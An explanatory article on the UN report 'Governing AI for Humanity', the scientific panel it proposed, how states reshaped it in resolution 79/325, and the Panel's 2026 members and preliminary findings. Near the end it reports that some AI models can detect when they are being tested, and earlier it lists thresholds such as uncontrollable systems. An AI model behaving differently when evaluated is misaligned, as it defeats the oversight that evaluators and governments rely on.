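# The UN Advisory Body Report "Governing AI for Humanity" and the Scientific Panel on AI It Proposed

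## The September 2024 report and the scientific panel it designed

*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) is a report on international cooperation over artificial intelligence. The UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts appointed by Secretary-General António Guterres eleven months earlier, published it on 19 September 2024. The first of its seven recommendations was to create an international scientific panel that would tell governments what AI systems can do, what risks they carry and where researchers still disagree, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for the climate. Governments took up the idea three days later in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a panel through resolution 79/325, on terms that differ in several ways from those the Advisory Body had proposed.

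### The Advisory Body and its consultations

Guterres had first proposed such a group in 2020, and he convened it on 26 October 2023 for twelve months. Its 39 members came from 33 countries and served in a personal capacity. There were over 2,000 nominations, according to a UN (2024) press release. The members included government officials, academics, campaigners and people from the companies whose products were under discussion. The two chairs were James Manyika, a senior executive at Google, and Carme Artigas, who was Spain's state secretary for digitalisation and AI when Guterres appointed her. Natasha Crampton of Microsoft and Mira Murati of OpenAI were also members.

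Guterres asked for two reports. The first, due by the end of 2023, was to lay out options for governing AI internationally. The second, due by 31 August 2024, could detail the functions, form and timeline of a new international agency. The second report came out about three weeks late and did not recommend creating an agency.

The interim report, the UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2023), appeared on 21 December 2023, less than two months after the group's first meeting. It listed seven functions that international institutions might perform, from soft ones such as building scientific consensus to hard ones such as enforcing rules. At the soft end, the members wanted an independent, expert-led process "in a manner similar to the IPCC", reporting perhaps every six months. They described their own group as, in a way, the start of that process.

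The Advisory Body spent much of the following year consulting. It held 18 "deep dives", sessions on single subjects such as children, agriculture or open-source models, and more than 500 experts took part. Over 150 organisations and 100 individuals sent more than 250 written submissions. In May 2024 the office of the UN's technology envoy ran a survey for the Advisory Body on AI risks, and 348 experts from 68 countries answered it.

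Of those respondents, 71 per cent were concerned or very concerned that harms from AI would become substantially more serious or widespread within 18 months. Damage to the reliability of information worried the most people (78 per cent). Fewer than half were worried about AI systems acting autonomously in ways nobody intended, a category that included loss of human control. Respondents from outside the UN's Western European and Others Group, which includes North America and Australia, gave higher average ratings of concern for 12 of the 14 kinds of harm listed. The gap was widest for wrong information from AI in critical fields such as medicine, which respondents outside the group rated 3.88 on a five-point scale and those within it rated 3.53.

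The Advisory Body treated these differences as evidence that a risk assessment drawn from a few countries would miss the concerns of people elsewhere. That is a fair reading, but the evidence is weak. A difference of a third of a point on a five-point scale is small. The envoy's office also built its invitation list from its own contacts and the Advisory Body's, then added people whom earlier respondents had suggested, so the percentages reflect the views of a network of interested experts.

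The final text reflects a majority consensus. Members affirmed "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with it and did not have to endorse every point. The report does not name dissenters, so readers cannot tell which proposals the whole group supported.

### Three gaps and seven recommendations

The Advisory Body's case for new institutions rested on three gaps in the existing arrangements: in representation, in coordination and in implementation.

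"Governing AI for Humanity" assessed representation by counting which governments had joined each of seven recent AI initiatives outside the UN. These ranged from the 2019 principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, to the ministerial statement of the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. Seven countries had joined them all: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Another 118 had joined none: 48 in Africa, 44 in Asia and the Pacific, 25 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and one in Eastern Europe.

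The figure of seven is partly an artefact of the sample. Those seven countries make up the G7, and one of the sampled documents was a statement by G7 ministers, so no other country could have taken part in all of them. The figure of 118 is harder to attribute to the sample, although the Advisory Body did leave out purely regional agreements and the UN's own work, such as the 2021 recommendation on AI ethics from UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency. It also did not count a country as taking part merely because the European Union or African Union did. Still, most countries had no part in producing the sampled texts. The Advisory Body saw the same imbalance in national and regional efforts to assess the science of AI, where it could affect who decides what an assessment covers, who funds it and who carries it out.

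The report also criticised a lack of coordination. Groups of countries were not obliged to make their rules compatible, and no global mechanism linked the bodies that write AI standards or the international research efforts on AI. Coordination was also lacking within the UN. The Advisory Body listed 29 documents on AI from UN and related organisations, none of them binding, which had been developed field by field without an overall strategy.

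The report used "implementation gap" to mean that even widely signed commitments often led to nothing, because there was little follow-up or accountability and many countries were short of the skills, data and computing power needed to act on them.

Seven recommendations followed.

1. An independent scientific panel would assess AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties.
2. Governments, companies and civil society would meet twice a year at the UN for a policy dialogue on AI governance.
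3. Standards bodies, companies, civil society and members of the scientific panel would form an exchange to keep a register of AI standards and find what is missing from it.
4. A network of UN-affiliated centres would offer training, data and compute (the computing power needed to train and run AI systems).
5. A global fund would help countries that could not otherwise obtain those things.
6. A global data framework would set common definitions and principles for the data on which developers train AI.
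7. A small AI office in the UN Secretariat would support the other six and advise the Secretary-General.

### The proposed panel

The Advisory Body's case for the panel starts from an imbalance of information. AI is a fast-moving field that produces a lot of information, some of it hype, and the companies that own the expensive laboratories know far more than anyone outside them. The Advisory Body believed this confusion helps large companies and hurts policymakers, civil society and the public. It also worried that the cost of compute had moved basic research from universities to companies, where financial interests might influence it.

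The proposed panel would not necessarily do research of its own. Its members would gather what others had found, distil it and translate it for non-specialists, in three kinds of publication:

- an annual report on capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties, marking where scientists agree and where they need more research;
- quarterly digests on areas where AI could help reach the Sustainable Development Goals, the 17 development targets that UN members set for 2030;
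- ad hoc reports whenever a new risk or a serious gap in governance came up.

The mix of reports matters politically because many of the 118 absent governments care more about development than risk. The most frequent reports would cover development, while the annual and emergency reports would cover risk. A 2024 study of scientific assessments by Hadrien Pouget and Claire Dennis, summarised in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), similarly advised covering benefits as well as risks in order to engage as many states as possible.

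The Advisory Body hoped the panel would encourage scientists to do more research in public institutions. The panel would also give governments regular independent assessments and give the public an impartial source of information.

Thirty to fifty people would sit on the panel, unpaid and in a personal capacity. States could nominate candidates and candidates could nominate themselves, as with the Advisory Body. The membership would have to be diverse by region, gender and discipline, and might rotate. The panel would run for an initial three to five years, and the Secretary-General would then review whether to extend it. Members would meet online, and perhaps twice a year in person, rotating between cities that host UN bodies. They could form working groups on particular themes and bring in outside academics.

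A steering committee would develop the research agenda, oversee how resources were allocated and review the panel's work. Staff would come from the proposed AI office and from agencies such as UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's agency for digital technologies. The panel would still reach its findings and conclusions independently.

The Advisory Body also told the panel to build on work at the OECD and elsewhere, including a scientific report that the British government had commissioned and that had appeared in interim form in May 2024. Bengio chaired that report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), with an advisory panel that included officials and scientists from many countries. The project has continued, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026) lists advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international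 organisations. It overlaps with the proposed panel's annual report on capabilities and risks, but the UN has 193 member states, and the Advisory Body thought only the UN could supply that reach.

Nearly every other recommendation relied on the panel in some way. Its annual survey of risks would help shape the policy dialogue's agenda. Its review of the state of the art would inform the training network and the standards exchange, where some panel members would also sit. The global fund's managers might also take scientific advice from the panel. It therefore made sense to build the panel first, and a late or weak panel would hold back several other bodies.

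Two further jobs are outside the panel's formal mandate. For one of them, the Advisory Body wanted the panel to coordinate a process for defining degrees of openness in AI models, so that users and policymakers could see which parts of a model were open. Companies use "open source" for anything from publishing a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) to releasing the code and data too, and some call a model open when very little of it is.

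The other job was to watch for the point at which the world might need a stronger agency, with powers to monitor and enforce. The Advisory Body suggested some thresholds: developers might be about to build systems that nobody could control or contain; someone might deploy systems that nobody could trace back to a person, company or state; or systems might show signs of "superintelligence", which it judged absent in 2024. It proposed that the panel commission research on this question as part of its quarterly digests. The mandate reserves those digests for development goals, so a warning about uncontrollable systems would fit better in the ad hoc reports.

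### Why the Advisory Body did not copy the IPCC

The IPCC is the best-known body of this kind, and it works quite differently from the proposed panel. It is a panel of 195 governments. Two UN bodies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, set it up in 1988. According to the IPCC, government delegates meet in plenary at least once a year and decide by consensus on the budget, the work programme and the outline of each report. They also elect a Bureau, currently of 34 scientists, which selects authors from the nominees of governments and observer organisations.

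Hundreds of unpaid experts then assess the published literature. According to IPCC's *Preparing Reports*, outside experts review the first draft, and experts and governments together review the second. The authors also write a short summary for policymakers, which government delegates go through line by line until they agree on it. The IPCC (2024) says the authors take part so that any change stays consistent with the science in the full report. Governments endorse the long chapters without discussing them line by line. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The IPCC* (2008), the content stays relevant to policy but avoids telling governments what to do.

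This process gives governments ownership of the text, since a minister cannot easily dismiss a sentence that her own delegation approved. But it is also slow and political. *Governmental Approval*, a study that draws partly on observation of plenary sessions between 2014 and 2022, treats the approval session as diplomacy entangled with the climate negotiations. Hughes (2024), in *The Politics of Approval*, documents unequal participation and notes that governments often receive the final draft a day, or even an hour, before the session opens, which leaves small delegations little time to work on it. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), Tony Oweke, a former negotiator on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, says that a full cycle takes six to seven years and that approval has grown harder as climate change has become more politicised.

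The Advisory Body also looked at other precedents, including the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation, which has reported on the dangers of radiation since the 1950s, and IPBES, an intergovernmental platform on biodiversity. IPBES resembles the IPCC in having a plenary of member states, but its cycle is about three years. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) had already outlined a "Commission on Frontier AI", with the IPCC, IPBES and the scientific panel on ozone depletion as possible models.

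The Advisory Body praised the IPCC for building a shared understanding that made cooperation easier, but said that none of the precedents was perfectly suited to AI and that nobody should replicate them directly. The final report gives little reason for this. The interim report gives slightly more, saying that too many kinds of people build and use AI, in too many settings, for an exact copy to work. The fullest argument came from a workshop that the Advisory Body held in London in February 2024 with the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences. The Royal Society's summary, *The United Nations' role in international AI governance* (2024), contrasts the relatively stable evidence and indicators on climate change with the constant change in AI. It also says the underlying difficulty is that legitimate international consensus takes time, and AI keeps developing in the meantime.

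The Advisory Body kept the part of the IPCC model in which experts synthesise research, but dropped the part in which governments decide the outline and approve the summary. This makes reports faster to produce and keeps delegates from bargaining over sentences, but it also means that no government would have formally endorsed the panel's work. Governments would only have read the findings and could have discussed them in the policy dialogue "as appropriate". As Oweke points out, too much government involvement damages scientific credibility, while complete isolation from governments makes the science irrelevant to them. The proposed panel leaned towards isolation. This was probably the right choice for a technology that changes every few months, since a report that took six years to approve would describe systems no longer in use.

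### What the design left unsettled

Dropping the plenary also left the proposed panel without a body to set its procedures, which the plenary does at the IPCC and IPBES. The Advisory Body did not say who would do the plenary's work instead.

The report specifies who may nominate panel members but not who would choose them. Secretary-General Guterres had chosen the Advisory Body's own members, and the report presents that process as the model. It also lists helping with the panel's recruitment among the tasks of the AI office, which would report to the Secretary-General. This suggests that the Secretary-General would choose the panel's members, but the report never states this, and it sets no limit on how many could come from one country. Nor does it specify who would sit on the steering committee, which would be the most powerful part of the structure because it would set the research agenda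 and oversee the money.

The report gives even less attention to funding, with no budget for the panel and no source of money. Members would be volunteers, and the staff would come largely from existing UN bodies. The IPCC also relies on volunteers, but it has a trust fund for contributions, and IPCC's *Structure* describes support units that host governments pay for. It also has hundreds of authors and several years per report. Over three to five years, the proposed panel's 30 to 50 members, who would have other jobs, would have to produce three to five annual reports and twelve to twenty digests, plus whatever emergencies required. The Royal Society's summary had warned that very frequent assessments might need significant resources to attract and keep good people. Working groups with extra members would help, but they would also need funding.

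The final report was weaker on conflicts of interest than the interim report, in which the Advisory Body had written that institutions governing AI must make every effort to win public trust, "including by preventing conflicts of interest". The final report's paragraphs on the panel contain no rule on conflicts. They do not require members to declare funding or shareholdings, limit the number of company employees, or set a procedure for stepping aside. According to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), which recommends the IPCC's process as a guide for AI, the IPCC's policy requires experts to declare conflicts at the outset. The omission matters more in AI than in climate science because so many of the people who understand the most advanced systems work, or have worked, for the firms that sell them. Banning these people would deprive the panel of expertise it needs,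 but the Advisory Body could easily have asked for disclosure, which would have placed almost no burden on the panel.

Access to company information is the most serious omission, since the panel's whole purpose was to narrow the gap between AI companies and everyone else. The interim report had called for "arrangements with companies on access to information". The final version only expressed hope that companies would share information with the wider AI community, and offered the UN as a "safe harbour" where researchers could exchange ideas. The design neither required companies to hand over test results or details of their training data nor offered any particular reward for doing so. Participants at the London workshop had noted months earlier that companies would need clear incentives to take part because, unlike in international aviation, a firm can sell AI without sharing any information.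 A panel that reads published work can still usefully separate good evidence from hype, but it cannot report findings that companies keep private.

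## How states changed the panel, September 2024 to August 2025

UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact on 22 September 2024, three days after the Advisory Body's final report came out. Diplomats had been negotiating the compact since the spring, with Sweden and Zambia in charge of the drafts. Every draft had included a scientific panel, so the compact's commitment to one did not originate in the final report.

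### A commitment older than the report

The first draft of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*, dated 1 April 2024, already provided for an "International Scientific Panel on AI". The panel would report every six months, draw on national and regional horizon-scanning (the systematic search for coming developments) and give early warning where necessary. It would also support common definitions and methods of assessment.

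The likely source is the interim report, in which the UN AI Advisory Body had suggested the same six-monthly schedule and asked for horizon-scanning. The resemblance grew in May, when the United Nations' first revision of the compact had states undertake to "assess the future directions and implications of AI and emerging technologies". The first function on the interim report's list was to "assess regularly the future directions and implications of AI". The United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel correctly traces it to both the compact and the Advisory Body's recommendations, though the interim report had the most influence.

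The final report probably came too late to affect the negotiations. Its seven recommendations leaked on 2 July, according to DENIC's *Current Happenings in the Internet Governance Context in July 2024* (2024), a bulletin from the registry for Germany's .de addresses. Negotiators could have used them that summer, but there is little sign that they did. By then the text on the panel was shrinking. The six-monthly schedule and the early warnings had been removed in May. The draft of 26 June dropped the work on common definitions and methods, as Digital Watch's *Second revision of the Global Digital Compact made available* (2024) records. It also changed "scientific consensus" to "scientific understanding".

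In mid-July Sweden and Zambia put a third revision through a silence procedure, under which a text stands unless a state objects by a deadline. More than ten governments and blocs objected, including the United States, Russia, the EU and the Group of 77 and China, the negotiating bloc of 134 developing countries. Some of the Western objections were to the plans for new institutions, and CCIA (2024), a trade association of technology companies, also warned that new bodies might duplicate existing work. Surasky (2024), in *Error 404-Global Digital Compact Not Found*, compared the leaked third revision with the second and found that every change to the AI commitments made them vaguer or narrower.

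The adopted text kept the panel, in wording almost identical to July's. As reproduced in ITU's *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence*, it commits states to a multidisciplinary panel "with balanced geographic representation" and to "evidence-based impact, risk and opportunity assessments". States left the panel's size, membership and working methods to a further negotiation in the General Assembly, where they could consider the Advisory Body's detailed design but did not have to follow it.

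### The first drafts of 2025

Costa Rica and Spain led that negotiation as co-facilitators. They consulted states twice and outside groups once, and on 28 February 2025 they set out their ideas in the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025). Its plan for the Panel was the most ambitious of the year. The Panel would assess AI's capabilities, opportunities, impacts and risks. It would also look for emerging developments, give early warnings about fast-moving technologies and start its own research on gaps in countries' capacity. A selection committee would oversee an open nomination process.

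The paper's introduction also lists "capability" assessments among the things the compact had called for, but the compact does not use that word. Whether or not the addition was deliberate, it brought back a subject that the Advisory Body had wanted and states had left out.

Three weeks later, on 19 March, the co-facilitators issued a zero draft, the UN's term for a first full text. It still included capabilities, but not early warning or horizon-scanning. Early warning had now been added to and removed from the UN's drafts twice in a year.

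The zero draft split the Panel into two committees, according to *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) by CADE, a civil society project that followed the talks. The Secretary-General would appoint an Expert Committee of 20, and the General Assembly would elect an Advisory Committee of 40, with equal numbers from each of the UN's regional groups. All 60 members would serve in a personal capacity. The Advisory Committee would "contribute" to the Panel's work, while the Expert Committee would define the research areas, set up working groups and oversee everything the Panel published, much as the Advisory Body had intended its steering committee to do.

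### What outside groups asked for

In Derechos Digitales' *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025), sent on 4 April, seven civil society organisations and three individuals complained that the meaning of "contribute" was unclear. They feared that a committee elected by governments could "mediate or neutralise" the experts' findings, and that unpaid experts would have little reason to join a panel that was not truly independent. They wanted the panel protected from companies as well as states, and asked that members disclose their interests throughout their terms, not only at nomination. They also wanted a mandate based on human rights law and a defined role for the UN's human rights office.

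They got about half of this. The Advisory Committee was dropped in May, and the adopted resolution requires continuing disclosure. But the resolution includes human rights only as a topic for the Global Dialogue, the annual UN meeting on AI governance that it also created, and not in the Panel's mandate.

The International Chamber of Commerce got more of what it asked for. In its comments on the zero draft, ICC (2025) requested a clear statement that the Panel would distil existing knowledge and conduct no new research. It questioned the meaning of "model biases", which the Panel was to identify under the draft. It also wanted private-sector experts among the members, arguing that companies make many of the breakthroughs. The adopted text restricts the Panel to existing research, leaves out model biases and does not bar company employees. The restriction to existing research cannot be credited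 to business alone, since the Advisory Body had not expected its panel to do original research either.

Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), at Oxford, proposed the most detailed alternative in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*. They wanted to give governments a role without slowing the work down, and proposed replacing the Advisory Committee with a council of 40 member states. Fifteen to twenty experts with no current ties to industry or government would write an annual report, using material from four working groups on capabilities and risks, impacts, accessibility, and development. Each working group could include up to three people with industry ties.

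The council would approve the list of experts and then the report. Any state on the council could add a dissenting footnote, but changing the experts' text would take a two-thirds majority. Morse and her co-authors borrowed that threshold from the General Assembly and the International Atomic Energy Agency instead of using the IPCC's consensus rule. They argued that governments would be more likely to publicise and use a report they had endorsed.

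The footnotes were a good idea because they would have recorded disagreement without delaying publication. The power to amend is harder to defend, because it would have let twenty-seven governments rewrite a scientific finding against the judgement of the people who made it. Negotiators took up neither idea, and they did not exclude experts with ties to industry or government. The closest match in the final resolution is that the Secretary-General assembles a list of experts and states approve it.

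### How much say governments should have

After five readings of the zero draft, the co-facilitators produced a very different text on 15 May. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) summarises it. The revised text merged the two committees into a single panel of 40 and removed "capabilities" from the mandate. An Independent Appointment Committee of 20 would choose the panel's members. The Secretary-General would appoint ten of the committee's members, and states would nominate the other ten for election by a new "Plenary on AI". The plenary would be a subsidiary of the General Assembly and meet twice a year to discuss the Panel's work and give it input.

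This draft came closest to the IPCC's model, although the new plenary's tasks did not include approving reports. It also matches Tony Oweke's account, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, of what developing countries wanted. Oweke, who negotiated for them, says they argued for a "tenuous link" through which governments could give guidance on administration and governance, and for more involvement in nominating experts. The "Global North", he writes, "fervently opposed any channel for potential government influence".

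Oweke explains the reasoning behind each position. Governments accept a scientific body as legitimate when it responds to their priorities and represents a range of national circumstances. Many developing countries had no part in earlier AI initiatives, and a panel they couldn't influence could easily have looked like another initiative that excluded them. The opposing argument is that scientists need to be free to report evidence that governments find uncomfortable.

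Oweke was a party to this argument, but his account fits the drafts and the EU's statement in August that it had consistently put the Panel's scientific independence first. As he tells it, the developing countries' request was fairly modest. Governments can set a panel's procedures without editing its findings, and a plenary limited to procedure would not necessarily have delayed any report. But whoever controls nominations has some influence over findings, even without a vote on the text.

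States agreed more readily about other threats to the Panel's independence, and protecting it from large technology companies had wide support. Governments also wanted to limit the influence of UN agencies, because these compete for mandates and shrinking donations, and some lobby governments for texts that favour them. Governments were unwilling to give the secretariat to the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. The zero draft had named that office, UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union, but the adopted resolution names none of them.

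The co-facilitators, Costa Rica and Spain, dealt with the dispute mainly by removing the plenary and the appointment committee. Their second revision, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*, came out on 4 June. Under this draft, the Secretary-General would recommend a "closed list" of 40 people, and the General Assembly would appoint them. The Panel would elect its own chairs, hear states' views once a year, and publish an annual report that was "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", as the IPCC's reports are. The co-facilitators also softened the rule on conflicts of interest, which only "encourages" candidates to disclose them.

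Oweke attributes the vagueness to expediency, saying that states left out most operating principles because they could not agree on a full set. The Panel has no plenary to set procedures, so its chairs and vice-chairs would have to decide how to prepare reports and what counts as a conflict of interest.

### The last drafts

The United Nations' third revision, dated 24 June, restored some of the detail. It "requires" disclosure of conflicts of interest, as the zero draft had, but it refers to all conflicts, where the earlier June text had specified "actual, potential and perceived" ones. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) lists the other additions. The Panel could form working groups and consult outside experts, and it would update the General Assembly up to twice a year. No more than two members could share a nationality, and UN employees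 could not serve.

The co-facilitators also made it explicit that the resolution did not cover military uses of AI. In July they extended the exclusion to the Panel's activities.

The United Nations' fourth revision, of 17 July, removed the limit on members by nationality and the instruction to give "due consideration" to candidates nominated by states. It added a limit of two members from any one affiliation and a request to consider candidates from countries at varying levels of technological development. The adopted text includes all four provisions, but omits a phrase from June that had put "other nominations" on the same footing as those of states. Anyone can still answer the open call, but only governments' nominees have an explicit claim to consideration. This gave the developing countries part of what they had sought in May.

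By this stage the Panel was no longer the main difficulty. According to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025), the most significant late change was to the Global Dialogue and concerned whether it should lead to a negotiated declaration.

### The report and the resolution compared

Resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), is four pages long and sets out the Panel's terms in a few paragraphs. The table compares these terms with the Advisory Body's design.

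| | The Advisory Body's report, September 2024 | Resolution 79/325, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Survey capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties | Assess opportunities, risks and impacts, using existing research |
| Outputs | Annual report, quarterly digests on development goals, ad hoc reports on new risks | One annual summary report, with thematic briefs if the Panel wants them; up to two updates a year to the General Assembly |
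| Size | 30 to 50 | 40 |
| Nomination and appointment | States nominate, or candidates nominate themselves; no stated appointing authority | Open call; the Secretary-General recommends 40 names and the General Assembly appoints them; at most two per nationality or affiliation; no UN employees |
| Term | Three to five years for the panel as a whole; members might rotate | Three years for each member |
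| Leadership | A steering committee of unstated membership | Two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and up to three vice-chairs; members elect them all |
| Conflicts of interest | No rule | Candidates must disclose conflicts when nominated, and members must keep doing so |
| Staff and money | Staff from a new AI office and UN agencies; no budget | Staff from across the UN within existing resources; voluntary donations, which must be public |
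| Military AI | No exclusion in the panel's terms | Excluded |
| Renewal | The Secretary-General reviews the panel after its first three to five years | The General Assembly may decide at its review of the compact, in the session that opens in September 2027 |

States answered several questions that the Advisory Body had left open, most importantly who appoints the members and whether they must declare their interests. The resolution requires these declarations but does not specify who checks them, whether the public may see them, or what happens when a conflict is serious. It has no provision on access to information held by companies, which the Advisory Body had also failed to secure.

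The loss of the word "capabilities" has a limited effect, because nobody can assess the risks of AI systems without describing what they can do. But companies' knowledge exceeds governments' most on capabilities, and a member who wants a chapter on them must now justify it under another heading. CADE does not record who wanted the word removed. The simplest explanation is that negotiators fell back on the compact's list of impacts, risks and opportunities, which every state had already accepted.

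States dropped the quarterly digests, which made the workload more realistic but removed the one publication devoted to development. Losing the steering committee matters less, because elected chairs at least answer to the other members.

The removal of early warning could be the most harmful of these cuts, depending on how the Panel interprets an ambiguous clause. The resolution provides for an annual report "including thematic briefs as it deems necessary", which might mean chapters within that report. Oweke reads it as allowing separate briefs between annual reports, with lighter scientific review, which would still let the Panel warn governments quickly about a new danger. If the briefs are only chapters, the Panel would have to wait for the next annual report or use one of its updates to the General Assembly.

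Governments ended up with very little control over what the Panel writes, since they do not choose its questions or approve its reports. They have more control over its membership, through nominations and the vote on appointments, and they can decide whether it continues. Under the second revision, states "shall" review the Panel as part of the compact's review. From the third revision onwards, the General Assembly "may" consider and decide on its continuation. That decision could come before the first members finish their three-year terms, so they will write their reports knowing that governments may soon decide whether the Panel continues.

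### Adoption by consensus

The General Assembly adopted the resolution on 26 August 2025 without a vote. The United States allowed this, although it did not let every text pass by consensus that morning. *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, the UN press account of the meeting, reports that the United States demanded a vote on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a grouping of former Soviet republics. It cast the only vote against that text, which it said duplicated other UN work.

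Denmark, speaking for the EU, said the outcome "sends a strong signal to the world" that the UN could still deal with fast-moving technology. It stressed the Panel's scientific independence and said developing countries in particular would benefit from the shared knowledge.

Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, called the resolution a "balanced and forward-looking foundation" and urged every delegation to support it. The Iraqi delegate said the group had shown "considerable flexibility", but that nobody should take this for a compromise on its core priorities, which were help in building AI capacity and a meaningful part in the decisions.

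## The Panel at work and the responses to it in 2026

The UN took applications for the Panel from 25 September to 31 October 2025. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the United Nations. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed the applications, Newsday (2026) reported. UN officials announced the Secretary-General's list of 40 on 4 February 2026, according to Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026), and the General Assembly voted on it eight days later.

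In 2025, governments were unwilling to give the Panel's secretariat to the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, but the office coordinates it, with some staff from the other two reviewing bodies. The UN says that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the findings do not need UN approval.

### The members

The Panel's 19 women and 21 men come from 37 countries, with two members each from China, Germany and the United States. Eight members are from Africa and nine from the G7, a much more even balance than in the seven initiatives that the Advisory Body counted in 2024. But counting by nationality overstates the change, because four of the eight Africans hold posts at universities in Europe or North America, according to the Panel's *Panel Members* page. Adji Bousso Dieng of Senegal, for example, teaches at Princeton.

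Most members are academics. Four work for large American technology companies: Girmaw Abebe Tadesse at Microsoft, Joëlle Barral at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel at Meta and Silvio Savarese at Salesforce. Andrei Neznamov works for Sberbank, a Russian state-owned bank that develops AI models, and Jian Wang founded Alibaba's cloud business before he became director of a Chinese research laboratory. No member works for OpenAI or Anthropic.

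At their first meeting, on 3 March, the members elected Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa of the Philippines as co-chairs. Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, won the 2018 Turing Award, the field's highest honour, and has become known for warning about the dangers of advanced AI. Ressa, a journalist, co-founded the news site Rappler and shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize.

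### The vote of 12 February

The General Assembly appointed the 40 members by 117 votes to 2. The United States, which had asked for the vote, and Paraguay voted against. China, Russia and many American allies voted in favour. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the remaining 72 member states did not vote.

The United States had let resolution 79/325 pass by consensus six months earlier, but its delegate now called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). She told the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. Newsday quotes her as saying the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. She also objected to "the non-transparent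 way" in which the UN had chosen the members.

The first complaint doesn't fit the Panel well, because the Panel has no power to regulate. The complaint about transparency is stronger. The UN has named its selection criteria, which include expertise, discipline, region, gender and nominations by states, but it does not explain in its public account how the reviewers narrowed 2,600 applicants to 40.

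Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to one member, Neznamov. Its delegate said that his links to Russian institutions, including his post at the bank, raised "serious concerns regarding a potential conflict of interest". States were voting on the whole list, so Ukraine could not vote against him separately.

Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted that anyone had called a vote and asked for developing countries to have a fair part in AI governance. China wanted the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". Cyprus, on behalf of the EU, said that scientific excellence and independence would be essential to the Panel's legitimacy. Britain asked members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and then publish those procedures. The UN's account of the meeting includes no explanation from Paraguay or Tunisia.

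### Four months to write a report

The Panel had to present something at the Global Dialogue in Geneva in early July. At a General Assembly session on 19 June, Bengio and Ressa described how the Panel had approached this. UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026) is a machine-generated transcript of that session.

Members ranked the subjects they wanted to work on and split into seven working groups. Each group had a volunteer facilitator, who kept it on schedule but had no extra say. Any member could read any group's drafts and attend its meetings. In April the whole Panel met for three days in Madrid, where it settled the structure of the report and formed a small editorial group to make urgent decisions. Most members were attending two or three meetings a week. Ressa said they had roughly a month to debate the content and argued mainly about the balance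 between risks and opportunities. Differences between nations caused less trouble.

In Madrid the members also discussed what to do if one of them strongly objected to a conclusion. They agreed that every member would read the finished text and either approve it or register a disagreement, which the Panel would print at the end. No member could veto the majority's view. Ultimately, no one registered a disagreement.

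The Panel's account of the process mentions no outside review like that of IPCC drafts. Bengio told the General Assembly that a mechanism for consulting outside experts was still only a possibility. Nine rapporteurs from UN bodies assisted the Panel, including three from UNESCO and two from the UN's human rights office. Three editors from the UN University also assisted, and they answered to the Panel on matters of substance.

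### What the preliminary report found

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on 1 July. It has 58 pages and 386 references, and it covers seven domains, one for each working group:

- **AI science and its likely course.** Systems are moving from producing answers to acting on their own.
- **Science, health, education and agriculture.** Tools built for one task bring measurable gains where local services can make use of them.
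- **The economy.** Gains depend on investment in skills and data, and it is unclear who will capture them.
- **Security, systems and the environment.** AI agents, which pursue goals using software tools with little supervision, open new ways to attack critical infrastructure.
- **Human rights, information and democracy.** Harm comes mainly from how companies design and deploy persuasive systems, more than from single pieces of content.
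- **Culture, individual flourishing and child safety.** People are using chatbots for companionship and mental health advice well ahead of the safety evidence.
- **Management and governance.** Over 40 types of governance instrument exist, and few of them measure whether they work.

The Panel wrote about capabilities even though states had removed the word from its mandate. Its first finding is that AI capabilities are advancing faster than anyone can measure or govern them. On GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, the best models' score rose from 36 per cent in 2023 to about 95 per cent. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, the top score rose from 19 per cent in January 2025 to 88 per cent in 2026. The Panel also cites an estimate that the length of software task an AI system can complete doubles every four to seven months. A chart in the report, using measurements by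 METR, a research group that tests AI models, shows a doubling time of 6.6 months until October 2024 and 4.6 months since.

Tests of AI models are becoming less informative. Models may have memorised the answers, many score almost perfectly, and some can detect when they are being tested. Developers design most safety evaluations of their own models, and officials mainly see the results that companies choose to share. This leads to what the Panel calls an evidence dilemma, in which governments need evidence before they act, but it may arrive too late.

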